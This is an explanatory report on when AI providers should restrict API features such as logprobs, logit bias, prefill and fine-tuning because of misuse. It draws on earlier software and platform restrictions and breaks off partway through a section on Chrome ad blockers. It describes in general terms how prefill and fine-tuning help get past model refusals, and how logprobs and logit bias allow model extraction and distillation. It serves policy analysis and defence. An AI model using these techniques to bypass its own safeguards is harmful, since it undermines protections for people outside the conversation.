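# When AI providers should remove useful API features because of misuse

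## What do these API features do, and how can they be misused?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which defines the requests a customer's program can send and the form of the responses. Most requests submit text and get a reply. Providers have also offered finer controls that let a developer see the probability the model assigned to each word, push it toward some words and away from others, write the opening of its reply, alter its earlier replies, or train it further on private data. Each of these controls is an API feature, which researchers also call an "affordance", meaning something the interface lets a developer do with a model.

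Developers have built products on these features, but others have used them to get dangerous instructions from a model, to measure parts of it that the provider keeps secret, and to copy its abilities into a competing model. Since 2023 providers have restricted or withdrawn several of the features, and honest customers have lost tools they used. Whether the restrictions are worth that loss depends partly on what each feature does to the text passing through the model.

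### One request, step by step

Before a request reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI warns developers that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits. The full list of possible tokens is the model's vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens.

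The model takes the sequence of tokens and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the logit, a raw score for that token as the next one in the text. Logits can be positive or negative and follow no fixed scale, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. The system then picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word reply takes several hundred rounds.

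Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the tokens' probabilities before and after a developer adds 2 to the logit of "bed".

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Logit with bias | New probability | New logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 2 | 66.5% | −0.41 | 2 | 25.9% | −1.35 |
| bed | 1 | 24.5% | −1.41 | 3 | 70.5% | −0.35 |
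| roof | 0 | 9.0% | −2.41 | 0 | 3.5% | −3.35 |

The columns headed "logprob" hold log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gives each token. A token that is certain has a logprob of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative ones. Logarithms are convenient because a developer can add the logprobs of all the tokens in a passage to get the logprob of the whole passage.

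Many APIs have returned these numbers on request, and developers ordinarily use them to find out when a model's answer is uncertain. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives an example in which a model sorts news headlines into four categories. The model assigned a headline about a new smartphone to Technology with a probability that rounded to 100%. It assigned one about a tennis champion's debut in a symphony orchestra to Art with a probability of 97.23%, with Sports second at 1.39%. A publisher could accept the first automatically and send anything below some threshold to an editor. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* recommends a similar check on the gap between the top two candidates. The numbers measure the model's confidence rather than its accuracy, and OpenAI tells developers to test their thresholds before relying on them.

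The 2 added to "bed" is a logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens before softmax. In the example it moved "bed" from second place to a clear first. The scores of the other two tokens didn't change, but their probabilities fell because the three probabilities must add up to one. The ratio between "sofa" and "roof" stayed at about 7.4 to 1. In general, a bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds against each unbiased token by $e^b$. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and the extremes nearly ban a token or force the model to choose it. The model can still produce a word whose token is banned by spelling it with other tokens. Developers have used the setting to keep unwanted words out of replies and to limit output to a fixed set of answers.

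### Writing the model's side of the conversation

The model processes a chat as one long text too, with markers separating the user's messages from the assistant's, and continues it token by token. The developer's program usually sends the whole conversation with every request, including the model's earlier replies. The model can continue the text even if it didn't write those replies, so only the API limits what a developer can put in the assistant's turns.

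Prefill means writing the start of the model's current reply, which the model then continues. An early guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, used it to extract the name, size, price and color of a smart-home device from a product description. The developer wanted the output in JSON, a data format that programs can read, and so started the reply with an opening brace. The model then continued with the first field. Without the brace, it might have begun with an introductory sentence, which a program expecting JSON could not have parsed. A later version, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, also recommended prefill for keeping a model in character during role-play.

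Full-turn prefill inserts complete earlier replies in the model's voice into the conversation history. Developers use it to show the model a few examples of the answers they want. Safety researchers use it to plant a record of bad behavior and see whether the model continues it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) compares full-turn prefill with partial prefill. Its partial prefill stopped mid-sentence after about 25 words, so the model had to continue a half-finished thought. Its full-turn prefill was followed by a new user message, so the model started a fresh reply, which gives it an easier chance to change course. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 accordingly describes partial prefill as the more powerful technique.

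A developer can also edit turns that the model actually wrote. Programs that work on a task for hours do this to save space, replacing old messages with a summary. On recent Claude models, the history also contains thinking blocks, which are encrypted records of the model's reasoning. The API returns these blocks, and the developer sends them back with the next request.

In raw completion, the model receives plain text, with no chat format or roles, and continues it. Developers can use this to score possible answers instead of asking the model to write one. CAPPr, a software library for sorting text into categories, takes a list of candidate answers and uses OpenAI's text completion API to compute how probable each would be as a continuation of the prompt.

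Raw completion suits a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Opus 4.6 on a large body of text, then trained it substantially further to make it helpful, honest and harmless. A base model is the product of the first stage. It will continue any text it is given, whether a recipe, a contract or a forum argument, and nobody has trained it to refuse anything. Base models are mainly used to build assistants.

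Fine-tuning trains a provider's model further on a customer's data. An insurer with ten thousand correctly sorted claims might fine-tune a model to sort new ones. Logit bias and prefill affect only a single request, but fine-tuning produces a copy of the model with changed parameters, the numbers it computes with, and that copy answers every later request the customer sends to it.

### Three kinds of misuse, and who is harmed

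The most obvious misuse is obtaining harmful output, such as working malware, help with a weapon, or a script for defrauding pensioners. This mostly hurts people who never had an account with the provider. Prefill, full-turn prefill, fine-tuning and access to base models can all make this easier, because each gives the customer some control over behavior that the provider's training was supposed to determine. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists steering around unnecessary refusals as a former use of prefill. Any technique that does this will sometimes get past necessary refusals too.

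How much a feature matters for misuse depends on whether the public can use it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, it had already closed partial prefill to the public but left it open to its own automated auditor. Anthropic therefore told the model scoring the tests to disregard, for many of the criteria, any bad behavior that followed such a prefill, because outsiders could no longer produce it. That reasoning holds for one company's model but does not cover displacement, meaning misuse that continues by another route after a feature closes. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek as a provider that supports prefill, and anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, controls every step described above.

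Other people use API features to learn about the model itself. Recovering a model's internal parameters or dimensions through its API is called model extraction. The features most involved are logprobs, which expose the scores used to choose the model's output, and logit bias, which adjusts them. Carlini and colleagues used both to recover the final layer of some OpenAI models, with the company's permission. Extraction harms the provider, which has spent heavily on a design it keeps secret from competitors. There is little evidence so far of harm to anyone else, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" in learning that one layer. They note, however, that secrecy can help safety because an attacker who knows more about a model can attack it more easily.

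Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. It is a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to turn their own large models into cheaper ones. It becomes misuse when a customer distills a provider's model in violation of the terms of service. In the simplest form, the customer collects prompts, has the provider's model (the "teacher") answer them, and trains a "student" on the pairs. The student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the original cost. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

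Plain text is enough for distillation, but richer output makes it more efficient. Probabilities show how the teacher ranked the alternatives to the token it chose, and written-out reasoning shows how it broke a problem down. Input features such as prefill matter too. Libon and colleagues examined a defense that distorts the teacher's choice of tokens so that its answers make poor training material. In the range they studied, the student loses roughly 40% of its accuracy and the teacher 20%, and the teacher's loss affects every paying customer. They compared attackers with and without prefill and concluded that whether such a defense counts as effective depends on which attacker the evaluator assumes, which a provider can miss if it judges its features one at a time.

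Unauthorized distillation also harms the provider first, because a competitor avoids the costs of development. Harm to the public may come later. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* argues that a distilled model can acquire abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns of malicious actors getting powerful models with no guardrails. The argument is sound, but it depends on three conditions: the copier leaves the safeguards out, someone misuses the copy, and the copy offers more than the open-weight models already available. A company also has an evident interest in describing the defense of its own product as public safety. So when a provider closes a feature to prevent extraction or distillation, it asks developers to give something up first for the provider's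 benefit, whereas closing one to prevent harmful output protects other people.

### From monitoring to removal

Removing a feature is the most extreme of a provider's options. The responses below are ordered roughly by how much an ordinary developer loses, from least to most.

A provider that relies on monitoring leaves the feature unchanged, watches for suspicious patterns and acts against the accounts behind them. OpenAI, for instance, lets developers attach an identifier for each end user to a completion request, which helps it trace abuse to a person. But attackers adapt, and Carlini and colleagues judged that existing schemes for detecting malicious queries were often vulnerable to attack themselves.

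Rate limits cap how often a customer can use a feature. They help against extraction and distillation, which need many queries, but do little about harmful output, where one good answer may be enough for an attacker. They also give people a reason to open more accounts. Anthropic's figures for the three laboratories imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is not much for a business customer. A provider has to pool records across its users to catch one person behind many accounts, and this creates privacy risks.

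A provider can also leave a feature off by default, so developers have to turn it on. OpenAI's chat API, for example, has returned logprobs only when a developer requests them. This mainly prevents accidental exposure, since anyone intent on misuse will turn the feature on, but it also gives the provider a record of who requests it.

A provider can go further by forbidding the use of two features together while keeping each available separately. Carlini and colleagues found that their extraction attack cost a tenth as much when a request could use both logit bias and logprobs, so they proposed allowing only one of them per request. OpenAI had already stopped developers in 2023 from combining logprobs with an option that repeated the prompt. Such restrictions hurt developers who need both features in one request, but others may not notice them.

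A provider can replace a feature with a narrower one that does only what most people used the original for. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a block-list of tokens that the model may not produce, which would defeat their attack and preserve some of the legitimate uses. Anthropic points developers who used prefill to structured outputs, which hold replies to a format the developer specifies. Such replacements serve only the uses the provider foresaw, so they don't help developers with more unusual needs.

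Gated access limits a feature to users the provider has vetted or approved. Whole models can also be gated. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and invited researchers to apply for continued access, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Gating requires staff to judge applications, and it tends to favor people with institutional backing over independent developers who have a good reason to use the feature.

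A provider can remove a feature from new models only, as Anthropic did with prefill. Programs that depend on the feature keep working with older models, but their developers must choose between the feature and the newest model. They lose that choice when the provider retires the last model that supports the feature. A provider can also phase in a change by customer, as Anthropic did when it restricted edits to past turns for new accounts first.

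A provider can remove a feature from every model at once. It first announces the removal (the deprecation), and from a later date (the shutdown) requests that use the feature fail. This can be the cleanest way to stop an attack that depends on a single setting. Carlini and colleagues called removing logit bias "perhaps the simplest defense" against their attack, but noted that this would also remove legitimate uses, including methods that keep a model's output within set constraints and methods that imitate fine-tuning by shifting scores.

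## Did disabling risky features reduce attacks in earlier software?

Long before anyone sold access to a language model, software companies had to decide whether to restrict useful features that attackers could also use. Four of the features they restricted have left enough evidence to examine: a Windows feature that launched programs from USB drives, macros in Office documents, shared memory in web browsers, and a fast input and output system in Linux. Attack counts exist only for the first two, and attacks through each fell by well over half. Only the Windows case offers good evidence that computers also became safer overall.

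A fall in attacks through one feature can mislead in two ways. Attacks might have fallen anyway, so we need a comparison group, such as similar computers that didn't get the change. Attacks may also have moved elsewhere, which is called displacement. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) takes this idea from the study of ordinary crime, which can move to another place, time, method or target. For instance, when defenders blacklist a server that sends spam, its operator can change the server's address and continue.

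### AutoRun on USB drives

AutoRun started a program as soon as someone inserted a disc or drive into a Windows computer. For example, inserting the CD that came with a printer would open the installer. Windows read the instructions from a small file on the disc and ran them without first getting the user's approval.

This also helped worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A worm could write itself to every USB drive plugged into an infected machine, and the next computer to use the drive would launch it. Conficker was one of the best-known worms to use AutoRun. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 12* (Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate that it infected seven million computers at its peak.

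The scale of the abuse is harder to measure. Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues (2011), in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 11*, attributed 26% of the infections they analyzed to AutoRun on USB and other removable drives, and another 17% to AutoRun on network drives. Their data came from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that runs on more than 600 million computers each month. The tool detects worms but not how they arrived, so the analysts divided each worm's infections equally among its known ways of spreading. Shostack (2011), in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*, acknowledged that Microsoft did not know how many computers were "infected because of AutoRun", and doubted that anyone could collect good data on it.

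Microsoft restricted AutoRun in stages. In April 2009 it announced that the next version of Windows, Windows 7, would no longer let AutoRun launch programs from USB drives. That August it offered the same restriction as an optional download for the older Windows XP and Vista. In February 2011 it began to deliver the update automatically, and more than 500 million computers installed it over the following months.

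Honest users lost little, because they could still install a program from a USB drive by opening the folder and starting the installer themselves (Microsoft, 2009). Microsoft kept the old behavior for CDs and DVDs because it had not seen malware exploit them and because people burn CDs less often than they insert USB drives. Customers who wanted AutoRun back could download a tool that reversed the change. Some manufacturers kept it for their own products by making USB drives that Windows detects as CD drives.

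Infections fell within months of the update. Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that by May 2011 the removal tool was finding 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista. The Register (2011) reported 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the update than in the three months before it. The comparison with 2010 could include a decline that was already under way. Faulhaber and colleagues looked at a narrower period, from January to May 2011, and found that detections of the malware families that abused AutoRun fell by 62% to 82%.

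Windows 7 serves as a comparison group because it had the restriction before the update. The table shows what happened to Rimecud, a worm that relied heavily on AutoRun.

| Windows version | Gained the restriction from the 2011 update? | Change in Rimecud infections per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| XP, Service Pack 3 | Yes | −2.7 |
| Vista, Service Pack 1 | Yes | −1.3 |
| Vista, Service Pack 2 | Yes | −2.2 |
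| Windows 7 | No, already built in | −0.1 |

If Rimecud had been dying out for some other reason, such as better antivirus software, infections should have fallen on Windows 7 as well. This is the best causal evidence in any of the four cases, but it isn't conclusive, because Windows 7 started with fewer of these infections and a drop of 0.1 could be proportionally large. Before the automatic update, XP users were nearly ten times as likely to catch an AutoRun worm, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Windows Update Targets AutoRun Worms*.

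The published percentages also come mostly from computers that were kept up to date, because computers usually get the removal tool through Windows Update, the same service that delivered the restriction. The fall across all Windows computers was probably smaller.

The optional download seems to have achieved much less. It was available for almost a year and a half before the automatic update, yet AutoRun malware remained a serious problem throughout 2010, according to Help Net Security's *Huge decline of Autorun-abusing malware*. The people most likely to plug in an infected drive are probably not the ones who look for security downloads.

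The overall infection rate also fell on XP and Vista, at least for a while. In the second quarter of 2011 it rose on Windows 7, because several viruses and worms were spreading. Most of them were also spreading on XP and Vista, but there the drop in AutoRun malware outweighed them. This difference makes it hard to attribute the fall to a general improvement, such as the shutdown of the Rustock spam network in March 2011. In the second half of the year the rate rose slightly on every 32-bit version of Windows except XP. Batchelder and colleagues attribute part of that rise to the removal tool, which by then was detecting more kinds of malware.

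Several malware families that had used AutoRun switched to exploiting a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, and detections of that attack rose throughout 2011. The attack was a poor substitute for AutoRun because it worked only on computers without Microsoft's August 2010 fix. In the first half of 2011, exploits of all kinds accounted for about 6% of the infections that Faulhaber and colleagues analyzed, compared with 43% for AutoRun.

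Closing one route has limited effect on malware that uses several, such as the Conficker worm. In three weeks of data collected after the AutoRun update, 60% of Conficker's attacks used stolen or guessed passwords and only 6% tried to use AutoRun. Microsoft still found it infecting or attacking 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011, about 100,000 more than in the previous quarter.

### Macros in Office files from the internet

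A macro is a small program stored inside a document. Offices use macros to automate routine work, such as filling in a monthly report from a spreadsheet. Criminals emailed documents containing malicious macros and persuaded recipients to let the macros run. In Faulhaber and colleagues' figures for early 2011, macros accounted for only 0.3% of infections. A decade later they were a standard tool of email crime, and Wixey, in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, describes them as a longtime favorite of attackers.

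In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would block an old type of Excel macro by default. In February 2022, it announced the same for macros written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), the main macro language, in files from the internet. People could still run a blocked macro, but they had to click through and read a warning first. The rollout began in 2022, and Microsoft briefly rolled back the VBA block that July before resuming it.

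The email security company Proofpoint measured the response in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* and found that the use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly gives the underlying counts for VBA macros, which fell from just under 70 campaigns in October to just over 21 in June. A campaign is a set of related threats that Proofpoint's researchers have analyzed by hand. The counts don't measure how many emails the criminals sent or how many recipients got malware.

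Over the same months, attackers' use of ISO files (copies of whole discs) grew by more than 150%, and their use of LNK files (Windows shortcuts) grew by 1,675%, according to Information Security Buzz. Both can carry malware past the macro block. *Threat actors use new attack techniques after Microsoft blocked macros by default* (Paganini, 2022) reports that at least ten criminal groups started using LNK files after February 2022.

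Nobody had a comparison group. Proofpoint's period ended before the July rollback, and for much of it the block had not reached most users, so the company was largely measuring how criminals responded to the announcement. Such a response is plausible because criminals also have to prepare tools in advance, but it means that advance notice, which honest developers need, gives attackers time to adapt. The starting point for comparison was also a single month, October 2021, which may have had unusually many attacks.

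The rise in ISO and LNK files as macros declined makes it more believable that disabling macros caused the drop in their use. A general slump in email crime would have reduced every kind of malicious attachment. Sophos, the security company where Wixey works, also recorded fewer detections of common Office formats and more attacks using archives and disk images, including obscure formats such as ARJ and LZH.

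Microsoft clearly made one method less attractive, but the published numbers don't show whether total harm or the number of victims fell. Proofpoint's percentages start from different bases, so they can't be added together. A 1,675% rise from two campaigns would mean about 35, less than the drop of nearly 50 macro campaigns, while the same rise from ten would mean about 178, which is far more. Wixey also warns that archives can be harder for security products to inspect, so attacks that moved to them may have become harder to catch. But an unfamiliar file type may put off some recipients who would have opened an ordinary invoice.

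### SharedArrayBuffer in web browsers

SharedArrayBuffer lets several parts of a web page's JavaScript program, called threads, work on the same block of memory at once. Demanding web applications use it for speed.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two sets of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor throws away the result, but the discarded work slightly changes the speed of later reads from certain parts of memory. A program that measures those differences can infer data it has no permission to read. The program needs a very precise clock to do this, and it can build one from shared memory.

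Microsoft (2018) warned that JavaScript on a web page could use these techniques to read memory from the process running the page. A process is a running program with its own memory, and at the time a browser might keep data from several websites in the same process. A malicious page could then have read private data from another site, such as a bank's, open in another tab. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed the danger in its own experiments. The companies were acting on laboratory results rather than a count of victims.

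Browser makers moved very fast. Two days after their first announcements, *Meltdown and Spectre attacks* (Catanzaro, 2018) listed Edge, Firefox and Chrome as all disabling SharedArrayBuffer. Edge and Firefox also made their ordinary clocks less precise. Mozilla (2018) considered an older, long-term version of Firefox "less at risk" because it had never supported SharedArrayBuffer, and held that version's clock change almost three weeks until the next scheduled release.

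No one has measured how many attacks disabling risky features prevented, and it is hard to see how anyone could. *Security* (2018), a paper on when defenders can safely drop old protections, explains why an absence of attacks is ambiguous. The protection may have made the attack not worth the effort, or the attack may never have been worth it because attackers had easier ways to make money. When browsers disabled SharedArrayBuffer, they also made their clocks less precise, so nobody could separate the effects of the two changes.

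There is also no evidence of where attackers went next, because there was no known group of attackers to track. A thief who wanted banking passwords in 2018 could still send a fake login page by email, which is much easier than stealing them by timing a processor's operations.

The browsers later restored SharedArrayBuffer conditionally. Firefox's developers planned to bring it back first with sharing between threads switched off, which made it no more useful to an attacker than ordinary memory. They would then allow sharing only for sites that isolate themselves by cutting links to other sites' windows and loading outside content only if the source allows it. The browser can then run such a site in a process that doesn't hold other sites' private data.

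A malicious site can also isolate itself and get its precise clock back, but it will have little left to steal because the data its owner wanted is now in another process. The browser therefore doesn't have to check whether the owner is honest. But developers whose pages depend on material from many other sites, such as advertisements and embedded videos, have to rework those pages before they can use the feature.

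### io_uring in the Linux kernel

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, to read files and send data over a network, and each request takes time. *Harvest Season for SLUB* (2026) explains that io_uring makes this faster with two queues in memory that the program and the kernel share. The program can place a batch of requests in one queue, and the kernel puts the results in the other. This speeds up software that handles a lot of data, but it also added a large amount of new code to the kernel, where mistakes do the most damage because an attacker who exploits one can often take over the whole machine.

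Google learned how exposed io_uring was from a bounty program that pays researchers to break into Linux. Google (2023) reported that 60% of submissions in the preceding year had exploited io_uring. The company had paid around $1 million for those submissions, out of $1.8 million paid since the program began. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defenses had used an io_uring flaw.

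These were contest entries, and researchers naturally work on whichever component offers the best chance of a reward. The 60% therefore measures how easy io_uring was to exploit, not its share of attacks on real victims. The figure was still useful to Google, because a criminal would have had the same reasons to choose io_uring.

Google's response varied by product, according to Koczka (2023) in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*. Google disabled io_uring on its production servers, and in ChromeOS while it looked for ways to contain it. On Android, it blocked apps from using io_uring and planned to limit access to a few system processes. It was still investigating whether to disable io_uring by default in one of its cloud services. Google considered io_uring "safe only for use by trusted components". Linux itself kept the feature, so people who ran their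 own servers could still use it.

There are no before-and-after attack counts, but one bug shows how the restriction worked. Researchers had used this io_uring bug to attack Google's Pixel 7 phone. Koczka's personal view was that a malicious app could not exploit it directly, because apps could no longer reach io_uring. An attacker would first have to take over a system component, which is a separate and difficult task. *What is a "good" Linux Kernel bug?*, a post on the outside security blog Isosceles, likewise concluded that io_uring bugs could not let an attacker escape the restricted environment in which Android apps run.

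Unlike fixing flaws one at a time, blocking access to a feature also protects against flaws nobody has found yet. *Harvest Season for SLUB* shows that researchers were still developing new attacks from an io_uring flaw in September 2026.

The bounty program also offers limited evidence that disabling one feature shifts attacks to others. Google relaunched it in 2023 as kernelCTF, and later rules disabled io_uring on the main target. Zer0Con's *Exploiting a Missed Linux Kernel Patch in a KernelCTF Instance* (2024), a conference talk summary, attributes nearly 40 successful kernelCTF entries to flaws in nftables, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. Google then removed nftables from the main target as well, and InfoconDB's *Clash, Burn, and Exploit* describes a team racing to finish its attack before that happened.

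The 40 should not all be counted as displaced, because contestants at another hacking competition, Pwn2Own, had exploited nftables in 2022, before Google limited io_uring. Google's rewards also influenced what researchers attacked. On one kernelCTF target, Google offered $21,000 for an attack that avoided both io_uring and another risky feature, and half as much for one that used either. Criminals also pursue money, but Google set the amounts in this contest. A safer conclusion is that Linux had enough other flaws for skilled people to keep finding attacks after one component became unavailable.

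### How much misuse moves elsewhere?

None of the four cases shows what share of attacks stopped and what share moved elsewhere. The best measurement comes from a different kind of intervention, an international operation against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's site with traffic to knock it offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that before the first wave of seizures, the seized web addresses received about 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks later they received 2,500, while the replacement addresses that the sites' operators had set up received around 5,000.

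Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the original traffic had moved to the replacements, and about two thirds had disappeared from both the original and replacement addresses. Some of the missing customers may have gone to services the authorities never seized, so the share that moved could be larger. A second wave of seizures cut visits to the replacement addresses by 70%, but visits recovered within about two weeks.

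The study doesn't give a number that applies to software features, because a seized website, unlike a feature disabled by its maker, can reopen under a new name. It does show that displacement can be partial, which both supporters and critics of restrictions tend to forget. An intervention can still be useful when some attackers adapt, but a large fall in attacks through the closed route doesn't mean that harm fell by the same amount.

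How much attackers shift to other methods probably depends on how good their next-best option is. The AutoRun worms had to fall back on weak passwords or flaws already patched on many computers, and total infections on XP and Vista fell. Email criminals could send the same message to the same person with a different attachment, so switching was much easier for them. Language model providers can similarly ask how much harder an attacker's work would be without the feature, given the other tricks and open-weight models still available.

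### Who turns the feature back on?

Microsoft's two restrictions each changed a default but let users reverse it. This worked reasonably well because the person who had to reverse it was the potential victim. Someone with an infected USB drive has no reason to look for a tool that lets it infect the computer again. A criminal who sends a macro now has to persuade the victim to bypass a warning, which doesn't always work.

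Attackers use SharedArrayBuffer and io_uring from their own programs. Disabling these features by default would have been useless if any web page or app could turn them back on, so the browser or operating system had to enforce the restriction.

Language model APIs mostly have the same problem, because a customer intent on misuse can turn on any feature that is only off by default. The falls of 59% and 74% after the AutoRun update are therefore a bad guide to how much such a default would reduce API misuse. To stop a hostile customer, the provider has to refuse the request on its own servers or attach a condition that the customer can't easily exploit.

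Browser makers found an unusually good condition for allowing the feature, since a site that meets it loses access to the data an attacker would want. Google's more ordinary condition for io_uring on Android depends on who is using it, so somebody has to decide whom to trust. That is manageable on a phone, where the trusted components are a short list of system programs, but much harder for a company with many thousands of customers it has never met.

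Evidence about outright removal is the most limited, because none of these companies permanently removed its feature for everyone. The nearest examples are the temporary loss of SharedArrayBuffer and Google's decision to disable io_uring on ChromeOS and its own servers, and neither produced attack counts. These cases therefore can't show that full removal prevents more attacks than a well-enforced restriction does.

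Removal does have the advantage of speed. The browser makers moved to disable SharedArrayBuffer within days and worked out a safer version afterward. Microsoft took 22 months from its first AutoRun announcement to release the automatic update, partly because it wanted to protect legitimate uses and its partners had raised concerns. Worms kept spreading in the meantime. But the browser makers also had an easier decision, because SharedArrayBuffer was new and few developers had built anything that depended on it.

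## How did platforms fare when they withdrew APIs that developers had built on?

Platforms often have a commercial reason to withdraw an API, because the businesses that built on it may compete with them or cost them money. Microsoft had no obvious commercial reason to want fewer people using macros or AutoRun, but Google sells advertising and also decides what ad blockers can do in its Chrome browser. When a company with a commercial motive cites security, outsiders have to judge whether security accounts for all the access it removed.

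Android, Facebook, Chrome and Spotify all withdrew access that other companies' products depended on. Each platform kept its main restriction, though Google and Spotify relaxed some details after developers protested. There is little evidence on whether users became safer. The platforms' stated reasons explain Android's change well and most of Facebook's, but only part of Chrome's and very little of Spotify's.

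| Platform | What developers lost | Warning for existing apps | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2018–2019 | Reading text messages and call logs | 90 days | Access for default calling and texting apps, and for others Google approved |
| Facebook, 2014–2015 | Data about a user's friends | One year | A list of the friends who also use the app |
| Chrome, 2018–2026 | Deciding case by case which web requests to block | About six years | Blocking by rules set in advance |
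| Spotify, 2024 | Recommendations, track analysis, previews and more | None for apps still in development | Full access for apps with wider approval |

### Android's limits on text messages and call logs

*Providing a safe and secure experience for our users* (Bankhead, 2018) announced that Google Play, Google's app store, would limit which Android apps could ask for permission to read a user's text messages or call log. An app could read texts only if the user had chosen it as the default texting app, and call logs only if it was the default for calls. Google gave developers 90 days before enforcing the rule.

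Many apps had wanted only a small part of this access. A bank's app might ask to read every text just to pick up the code that confirms a customer's phone number. Google pointed developers to a narrower tool for that job, the SMS Retriever API, and to another that starts a text message when a user wants to share something.

Google required developers who still needed SMS or call log data to explain why on a form. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, warned that Google would remove apps that requested either permission if their developers had not submitted the form. XDA Developers objected in *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* that some apps depended on this data and that Google, rather than the user, now decided which apps could have it.

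Google reported that the number of Play Store apps with access to the data fell by 98% in 2019, according to Engadget's *Android saw a 98 percent drop in apps* (2020). MyBroadband describes the same figure as a fall in apps that got the data unnecessarily, but also quotes Google as saying that the remaining 2% need it for their core function. Engadget's version is probably right, because a count of apps that got the data unnecessarily wouldn't include apps that need it.

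A large fall was almost guaranteed, because Google controls the store and could remove any app that broke the rule. We can't tell from the 98% fall how many apps had misused the data, or whether theft of messages declined. But it means far fewer companies could collect private messages and later leak or sell them, which is a benefit even if most of those companies were honest.

Security explains the scope of this change. Google closed access to plainly sensitive data, offered substitutes for common uses, and based its exceptions on what an app does. Google makes its own calling and texting apps, but users could choose a competitor's app as their default and give it the same access. Google did have a commercial interest in the change, since people would be wary of buying Android phones if the system were known for exposing their data. But that interest matches users' own and gives Google no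 reason to close more than security requires.

### Facebook's friends data

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. Apps that people logged in to with a Facebook account could also ask them to share information about their friends. The Next Web's *Facebook shuts down friends data API to generate more trust among users* (2015) describes how people had to choose between exposing hundreds of friends without their knowledge and giving up the app.

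In April 2014, Facebook introduced a new version of its main interface, the Graph API, and gave existing apps a year to move to it. After April 30, 2015, apps lost all permissions to access friends' details and could see only those of a user's friends who used the same app, according to App Developer Magazine's *Upgrade Your App To Facebook Graph API v2.0+ by December 25*. Facebook also began to review apps that requested more than basic data. *What to Expect on April 30* (Cross, 2015) described the goal as giving people more control over what they share with apps.

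A year's notice did little to help a business whose product was the friend list. CloudSponge (2015), a service for importing contacts, reported that Facebook moved its app to the new version on May 4 and that its Facebook imports came back empty from then on. It concluded that Facebook was no longer worth keeping as a source. Developers of new apps had a similar problem, because an app with no users has no friends to list. In their petition, *Allow developers to access the list of friends*, they complained that Facebook had introduced a substitute way to invite friends but limited it to games with a "canvas", which run inside Facebook's own site.

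Privacy explains why Facebook stopped apps from collecting details about people who had never used them, and why it shortened the friend list to people who had chosen to use the app. It doesn't explain the exception for games, which a commercial interest fits better. Someone invited to a game has agreed to no more than someone invited to a calendar app, but the game keeps both friends on Facebook, while the calendar app takes them elsewhere.

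The change also did not remove the data that apps had already copied to their own companies' servers. Freitag writes in *Facebook API Now Requires Review for user_friends Permission* that companies such as Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used the earlier, wider access to get data on millions of people. An AI provider that closes a feature to prevent distillation faces the same limit, because its customers keep the outputs they have already saved.

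Facebook tightened its rules again in 2018. Freitag confirmed from an archived copy of Facebook's documentation that apps could still request the shortened friend list without a review in March of that year. Facebook then made review compulsory for these requests. In *API and Other Platform Product Changes*, Archibong (2018) announced stricter app review and more data protection in general, and presented both as a continuation of the controls from 2014.

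### Chrome's new rules for ad blockers

Ad blockers are among the most popular browser extensions, which are small programs that add functions to a browser. For years they relied on an interface called webRequest. When a web page requested an image or a script, Chrome sent the details to the extension, which could allow, change or block the request. An extension with this access could typically read everything its user did on the web, according to Chromium Blog's *Web Request and Declarative Net Request* (2019).

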